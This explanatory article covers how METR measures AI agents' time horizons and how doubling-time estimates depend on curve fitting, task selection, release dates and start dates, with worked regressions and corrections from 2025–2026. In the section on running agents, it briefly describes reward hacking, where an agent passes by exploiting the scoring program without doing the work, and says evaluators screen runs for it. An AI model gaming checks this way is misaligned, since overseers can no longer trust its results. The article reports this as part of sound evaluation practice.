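# Comparing estimates of how fast AI agents are improving across benchmarks

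## What a doubling time measures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. Several research groups estimate how fast agents are improving, and the best-known estimates are doubling times. A doubling time is how long it takes for the length of task that the best agents can complete to double, where length is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the measure and found a doubling time of about seven months. By November 2026, METR's estimate was 3.6 months, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

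Until then, researchers had mostly tracked progress through benchmark scores, the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. These scores are a poor guide to how fast models are improving. They level off once models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, even if the models keep getting better, and nobody knows how much a twenty-point gain on one benchmark would be worth on another. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that this left no meaningful way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on the same scale.

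### From one task to a time horizon

One of METR's tasks, munge_data, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes, which is the task's human time. METR gets most of its human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asking them to work as fast as they can, and averaging the times of those who succeed. When it has no usable timings, it estimates the human time.

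An AI model produces only text, so it cannot attempt munge_data on its own. It needs a scaffold, a control program that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. Every measurement therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), two of five models scored measurably lower after the testing software changed, probably because the earlier scaffold had suited them slightly better.

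METR lets each agent try munge_data several times (about eight in the original study), and an automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It does the same for every task in a fixed suite, which held 170 tasks in 2025. One of the shortest is a three-second multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. Agents fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. METR fits a curve to this decline in success rate, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

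Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes in METR's first estimates, so on the curve it had a 50% chance of completing a task as long as munge_data. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give looking up a fact on Google as an example of a task that long.

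### Common misreadings

Although the horizon is given in minutes and hours, it has no direct connection with how long an agent can work by itself. Nguyen and Fithian note that the method ignores how long the agent takes. If one agent finishes the munge_data script in five minutes and another needs two hours, both count equally as successes, provided they stay within the limits METR sets for each run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They look up fewer things, and they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

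Repeating a task does not make it longer under METR's definition either. A thousand separate jobs like munge_data would count as a 56-minute task done a thousand times, since a manager could give them to a thousand people at once. METR reserves long human times for work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to give munge_data to an agent with a 56-minute horizon therefore cannot tell from the horizon whether the agent will succeed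 always, sometimes or never.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegating work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, which would reduce the 56-minute horizon to about 9 to 14 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that some work needs success rates above 98% for automation to be worthwhile, and that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon without a much larger and cleaner set of tasks.

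The most consequential misreading is that the horizon shows how much of a job an agent can do. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recounted, optimists have taken METR's chart as a sign that human-level AI is close and pessimists as a sign that catastrophe is, though the chart measures neither, nor the number of jobs AI could displace. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot simply take over an eight-hour working day. METR's human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee would do more in the same hours. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are unusually tidy. Everything needed for munge_data is in the files, and a program can check the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and outcomes that no program can score.

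For similar reasons, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. METR argued that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

### Doubling time and yearly growth

A doubling time involves two kinds of time, and it helps to keep them apart. The horizon is in working time, the hours a person would spend on a task. (A month-long task, by METR's count, is 167 hours.) The doubling time is in calendar time, the months that pass between the first agent with a one-hour horizon and the first with a two-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every d months, a year contains 12/d doublings, and the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

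2^(12/d)

A horizon that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.7 times in a year and grows by a factor of about 3.3. One that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times and grows by a factor of about 10. The second factor is so much larger because halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, and 3.6 is about half of 7. For example, an agent with a horizon of 56 minutes has even odds of completing munge_data. After two years, its successors would have a horizon of about 10 hours if the doubling time were 7 months, and about 95 hours, or more than two working weeks, if it were 3.6 months.

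The conversion also works in reverse. The doubling time is the number of months between two horizons divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the horizons' ratio. In its January note, METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is 2.6 doublings at about 3.5 months each. Yet in the same note METR stood by a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

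The doubling time that Kwa and colleagues round to seven months is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 166 to 240 days. This is equivalent to growth by a factor of 3.4 per year, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.6. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is well outside the confidence interval.

### Level and slope

Suppose the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months. After t months it is

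H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line. This is why METR draws its chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. On such an axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. If the line bends upwards, the doublings are coming faster. On an ordinary axis the same data would lie flat for years and then shoot up even if the rate had never changed.

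Two numbers describe the line. Its level is how long the horizon is at a given date, and its slope is how fast the horizon grows, 1/d doublings a month. Two kinds of work can differ greatly in level but little in slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, reports that agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its visual interface than on software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. When growth rates are similar, a gap in level amounts to a delay. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months a doubling, which fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind.

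Measurement errors can likewise shift every horizon without changing the doubling time. If METR had hired faster people, who finished munge_data in 28 minutes and every other task in half the recorded time, every horizon would halve and the line would move down, but its slope would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. The uncertainty for a single model is large. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

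*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of human completion times. It found that a systematic error could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But doubling times are robust only to errors that affect short and long tasks alike. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated human times, and Tom Cunningham of METR has observed that if those estimates are too high or too low as a group, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

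### The published figures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Growth in the index is measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time. The table lists it alongside METR's figures.

| Estimate | What it follows | Published growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
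| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on 170 software and research tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 | Doubles about every 7 months | About 3.3 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Time horizon on METR's newer, largely software tasks | Doubles about every 3.6 months | About 10 |
| METR, July 2025 | Time horizons on several software and reasoning benchmarks | Doubles every 2 to 6 months | 4 to 64 |
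| Epoch AI | One score from many benchmarks | Points per year | None |

The last row has no yearly factor because the index has no external unit such as hours, so a score of 160 does not represent twice the ability of a score of 80. This scale is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, but it lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks that have no human completion times.

Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time the forecaster picks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, which started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the guess to 24 in case recent growth was faster. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have implied about 60 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for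 the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that wide interval, Cotra judged by early March that the forecast had been much too conservative.

Two figures in the table can be far apart and both be correct, because the rows cover different tasks, models and years, and one row uses a different unit. METR's January 2026 release alone contains three doubling times for overlapping sets of models: 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days counting from 2023, and 89 days counting from 2024. An analyst needs to know which of these gaps come from a change in the pace of AI progress and which come from how people chose to measure it.

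## Estimating one system's time horizon

METR estimates each system's horizon separately, then plots the results against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation doesn't use the release date, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow exponentially. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example because METR published both a 50% horizon (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon (about 25 minutes) for it. Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve they came from.

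### Timing people and running the agent

The original suite combined three collections of tasks. HCAST had 97 software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench had seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. In the 228-task suite of January 2026, each task typically has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

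METR counts only successful attempts, so it left out nearly half of its timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, where people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. In its January note, METR defended this by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It conceded that the human times would be longer if it treated a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours.

METR combines the times from successful attempts using a geometric mean, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean suits a method that works in ratios, since someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out. METR estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher. In the 228-task suite, 29% of the human times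 are experts' estimates.

METR then runs the agent on the same tasks. Before doing so, it picks a scaffold and fixes obvious faults using a small, separate set of development tasks, to avoid tuning the agent to the tasks used for the estimate. It launches six runs per task, down from eight previously, and limits the time and the amount of text the model may process in each. Staff then check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide which to rescore. METR reports that the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

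METR counts each run as a success or a failure, with no partial credit, although many tasks have continuous scores. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. RE-Bench problems have a fixed length of eight hours, so METR sets their pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some tasks are near-duplicates. The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 20 then counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one, rather than 20 times as much as it would if all tasks had equal weight.

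### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half for any slope.

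The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Doubling the human time divides an agent's odds of success by 2^β. On this curve, the factor is the same whether the time goes from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian dispute.

To find h and β, the fitting program looks for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. In symbols, it maximises

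Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over all tasks, w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and p is the curve's prediction for that task. Each agent gets its own h and its own β.

The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same two numbers. Solving the odds formula for t gives

T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and for 80%, where 1/0.8 − 1 is 1/4, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

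With GPT-5's figures, 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β). Rearranging gives (137/25)^β = 4, so β is ln 4 divided by ln 5.48, or about 0.81. Each doubling of the human time then divides GPT-5's odds of success by 2^0.81, or about 1.76. The odds are even at 137 minutes, so at 274 minutes they are 1 to 1.76, a 36% chance, and at half the horizon, about 68 minutes, they are 1.76 to 1, a 64% chance. Success declines slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 would have roughly a 67% chance on a task as long as munge_data (56 minutes), which is less than half its horizon, and a 27% chance on an eight-hour task.

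METR reads the 80% horizon off the fitted curve rather than measuring it separately, and the January note warns against treating the two horizons as independent. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks, the kind it completes 20% of the time, can have a lower 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

### The confidence interval

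METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data. In each round, it samples task families with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, recomputes the weights and fits a new curve. The original study did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

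For GPT-5, the interval runs from 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% success and from 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. A LessWrong user, tdko, quoted these figures at the time. Intervals this wide mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks, because another suite built to the same specification might have contained easier or harder ones. METR came close to testing this in January 2026, when it re-estimated GPT-5 on the enlarged suite. The horizon at 50% success rose by 55% to 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The new estimate was still inside the original interval for 50% success.

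The bootstrap treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for error in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. The bootstrap also assumes the logistic formula is correct, so the intervals do not account for errors in the fitting.

### The March 2026 correction

Such an error turned up early in 2026. Alexander Barry described it in a research note, *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR (2026) published on 20 March. METR's program had not been looking for the most probable h and β. It had been maximising

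10 × (the sum above) − β²

The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties, a technique called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here the penalty made every agent's curve slightly flatter than the data warranted.

A flatter curve makes the horizon too long for strong agents and too short for weak ones. A strong agent succeeds on most of the suite, so nearly all the evidence comes from short, easy tasks. A flatter curve that still fits those high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length. The reverse happens for a weak agent, whose evidence is mostly failures. The mistake therefore widened the gap between old and new models, which would have made progress look a little faster than it was. It also lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

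On 3 March, METR corrected its published figures by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. Horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In February, METR had estimated a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had tested. The correction lowered that by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, but raised the model's 80% horizon from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. GPT-5's figures of 137 and 25 minutes predate the correction, so its true slope is probably somewhat steeper than 0.81.

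A 17% change is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the difference between February's figure for Opus 4.6 and a rival model's corrected figure from March would have reflected the change in method as well as any difference between the models.

### How much the other choices matter

After finding one mistake, Barry tested choices that were defensible but could have been made differently. One concerns very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success but agents occasionally fail. These failures weigh heavily in the fit. On the logarithmic scale of the sum above, the penalty for a failure to which the curve gave a 0.1% chance is three times as large as for one to which it gave 10%. Fitting a flatter curve reduces this penalty but distorts the estimate for long tasks.

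Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the data for Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The note then compares about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, others used curves of a different shape, and a few smoothed the observed rates without assuming a formula. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for most other models varied less, because more of the suite's tasks were longer than their horizons and so constrained their curves at long task lengths.

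To choose between the methods, Barry hid one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and checked how well it predicted the agent's results on the hidden family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each agent evidently adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, found that the shared-slope version beat METR's on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy, and adopted it as the baseline for their own work.

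For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, some 30% below METR's corrected figure, and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. (Both follow from the adjusted figures and percentage changes in Barry's note.) A shared slope also means that the 50% and 80% horizons must have the same doubling time, because if β is the same for every agent, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon.

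The table gives Barry's estimates of how far each choice moves the results.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also wide |
| A different success curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Within 5–10% for most models, down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Lower for many recent models |
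| Allowing for noise in human times | Down about 30% for the strongest models, very uncertain | Up about 20%, very uncertain |
| No family weights, or no tasks under a minute | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

About 15% of the tasks are public, and a developer might have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. When Barry removed them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, the 40% drop in the third row. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On one of its problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. A more likely explanation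 than training on the public tasks is that the suite contains so few eight-hour tasks that a handful of them can move a horizon by several hours.

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but nearly all leave them inside METR's published intervals. Barry concludes that task selection adds more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. A reader of the chart can reasonably treat the newest and highest points as more likely too high than too low, by perhaps a third, and put little weight on the order of two models whose horizons differ by less than that.

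### A constant rate of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient shape, with no theory behind it of why agents fail at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

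where h is again the 50% horizon, now a half-life. An agent with an eight-hour half-life has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice and call it a two-day project. Ord takes it as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing at any one ruins the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

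The model has only one adjustable number per agent, so it makes a prediction that METR's does not. Setting p to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

T(80%) = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × h

The 80% horizon should be just under a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. For GPT-5 this is 44 minutes, against the 25 minutes that METR reported. The two curves also part company at other success rates:

| Success rate | Longest task on METR's logistic curve | Longest task with a constant failure rate |
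|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

GPT-5's results alone cannot rule out a constant failure rate, because METR's interval for its 80% horizon, 8 to 65 minutes, includes the 44 minutes that such a rate implies. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, and reasonably judged that close enough to a third given the noise. But other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than a constant failure rate implies. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than about three times. The regularization error explains some of this gap, because it lowered all the 80% horizons, but not all of it. In Barry's corrected fits for Opus 4.6, after a further adjustment for noise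 in the human times, the 80% horizon is still only 17% to 20% of the 50% horizon.

On METR's suite, agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, and succeed at long ones more often. One possible reason is that the risk of failing declines as a task goes on, for instance because an agent that misreads its instructions does so at the start. Another, which Ord raised in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Their average success rate can then fall slowly with length even if each task has its own constant failure rate.

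For example, suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 90 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. That is well below 0.322 and near what METR finds, although every task in the example follows Ord's rule exactly. On tasks longer than an hour or two, the agent fails at nearly all the hard ones, and the easy ones keep the average up.

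Ord noticed a similar pattern in people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing their own mistakes. But the human data pool people of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline, so they are weak evidence that people and agents differ fundamentally.

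### What a 50% success rate means

Tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at some, never at others, and sometimes at the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition allows for this by averaging the success rate over all tasks of a given length. A 50% horizon is therefore the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. It doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between attempts at the same task and how much from the choice of task.

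The difference matters to anyone who can make several attempts and recognise a correct answer. If every task at the horizon were a coin toss, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 87.5%. Under the pattern METR found for GPT-5, if the mixed third of tasks are coin tosses, three attempts succeed at least once on 62.5% of tasks, and no number of attempts can raise that figure above two thirds. However, under the same pattern, an agent that has completed a task once has about an 83% chance of completing it again, compared with 50% if every task were a coin toss.

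The same pattern limits what METR can learn from repeated runs. The fitting formula treats each run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", because six runs on one task mostly agree. Running every agent sixty times on each task would cost ten times as much and narrow the intervals only modestly. Adding new tasks would narrow them more, but measuring the strongest agents requires long tasks, which are the most expensive to write and time.

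### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

The formulas will produce a 99% horizon, but it would mean little. In the last row of the table above, two curves with the same 50% horizon give 99% horizons of 29 seconds and 2 minutes, and the data can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. The logistic estimate also falls among METR's single-step tasks, which resemble quiz questions more than projects. Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in success rates between these tasks and those that take more than a minute, so a curve fitted to both is a poor guide to reliability at such short task lengths.

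METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure the 99% horizon directly, according to its January note. Its whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. Even with 300 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three. If the tasks were too alike, they might not include the kind of problem that the agent fails on in real use.

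The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had an ambiguous instruction or a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98% at every length, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times at 50% and 80% success, 207 and 204 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because each agent's two horizons come from the same fitted curve. The more similar the slopes of these curves are across agents, the closer the two doubling times must be, regardless of what happens to the rare failures that would matter at a 99% success rate.

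## Fitting a doubling time to a series of systems

An analyst gets a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the horizons of many systems on a logarithmic axis. Forecasts depend much more on the slope of that line than on any one horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is about eight doublings longer, so at one doubling every 218 days, horizons would reach it about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

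### The regression

Five models from METR's January 2026 release are enough to show the method. Each set a record when it came out. (The example skips the other record holders of those years.)

| Model | Release | Months since GPT-4 (t) | Horizon in minutes (h) | y = log₂ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 23.4 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 25.1 | 121 | 6.92 |
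| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 28.8 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 32.4 | 320 | 8.32 |

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line y = a + bt, chooses a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. For these five models it is 131/650, or about 0.20. That is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b, or 5.0 months. With natural logarithms it would be (ln 2)/b.

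Points further from the average date have more influence on the slope. GPT-4's date is so far from the other four that it supplies 74% of the sum in the denominator. If its horizon were 6.9 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time would be 5.9 months.

Analysts often report R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. It is 0.99 here, and Kwa and colleagues got at least 0.96 for the series from 2019. These high values are only limited evidence of a good fit, because almost any line through a quantity that has grown a hundredfold will account for most of the variation. Leaving out GPT-4 lowers R² to 0.93 and shortens the doubling time from 5.0 months to 4.0.

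Kwa and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by fitting a new line to each bootstrap resample. The slope is uncertain by only about 19%, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift all the horizons together. The interval shows how much the doubling time might change with another set of tasks. It does not account for the analyst's choice of models and dates, or the possibility that the true trend isn't linear.

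### Systems, dates and reliability

METR and Epoch AI normally use only record holders, the models that scored higher than every earlier one. In METR's original suite, 17 of 33 models qualified. This suits a question about the best available systems, since analysts learn little about the frontier from a cheap model that scores below the record. But some models hold a record partly because random error raised their measured score. The series also depends on which models evaluators measured. METR warns readers not to assume that its list includes all the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

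Other selection rules produce trends for different groups of models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 from METR's 80% horizons, using only the 10 of 32 models in the dataset whose names contain "gpt". This rule includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well below the frontier, and excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3, so the resulting trend may not match the trend for OpenAI or for the industry.

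Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer first announced it publicly, while other analysts use the day customers could first use it. These dates are four months apart for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. If o3 is dated by its announcement, it comes before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then never held the record and drops out of the series.

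The date of measurement is a poor substitute for either. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon about two years after the model came out, so a chart that used measurement dates would put GPT-4 beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lag is shorter for newer models, but it varies. METR listed GPT-5 at its release, Claude Opus 4.5 after almost four weeks and Google's Gemini 3 Pro after eleven.

The table shows how several of these choices change the worked example, with and without GPT-4.

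| Change to the data | Doubling time, all five models | Doubling time without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Add Claude Opus 4 (101 minutes, May 2025), which set no record | 5.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Date o3 by its announcement and drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 months | 8.2 months |
| Shorten the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 35% | 5.2 months | 5.3 months |

The last row uses the largest reduction that METR's alternative success curves produced for recent models. None of these changes matters much over 32 months, but redating one model doubles the estimate over nine months. An analyst who reports the doubling time for a single year should therefore say which models it includes and how they were dated.

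Uneven release schedules can also skew the fit. Four of the five models in the example came out within nine months, so a line fitted to one point per model mostly describes 2025, apart from GPT-4's influence on the slope. If developers release models more often, recent months get more weight even if the frontier is moving no faster. One remedy is to fit the line to one data point per day, the best horizon available on that day.

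Changing the reliability level shifts the fitted line up or down far more than it changes the slope, and the height of the 80% line is in dispute. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong, separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. It can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. For the newest model in one version of the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the first definition gives about 110 minutes and the second about 5, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

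In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the second meaning, since its curve is fitted to all tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that the reanalysis had treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters to anyone deciding what to delegate to an agent, but it has little effect on the doubling time, because each definition shifts all the models' horizons by about the same factor.

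### The start date

The start date has changed the published figures more than any other choice. The table gives doubling times for METR's original suite, first from the 2025 study and then with models up to November 2025.

| Analysis | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues, without the tasks under a minute | 2023 to 2025 | 172 days |
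| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 143 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 109 days |

Kwa and colleagues saw the faster recent trend but did not rely on it, because it rested on seven frontier models and the difference between 207 and 172 days was within the margin of error. Their exploratory work, which covered only 2023 and 2024, had also shown that short series are unstable. Models from both years gave a doubling time of about six months, while those from 2024 alone gave about three. The team then wrote the tasks under a minute long to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the series back to 2019. This made the trend much more stable, but it also meant averaging over years that might no longer be a good guide. One sign of a change was that o3's horizon was already further above the long-run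 line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

In August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both single-year estimates are longer than METR's 109 days for models from 2024 onwards, which seems odd because that period consists of the same two years.

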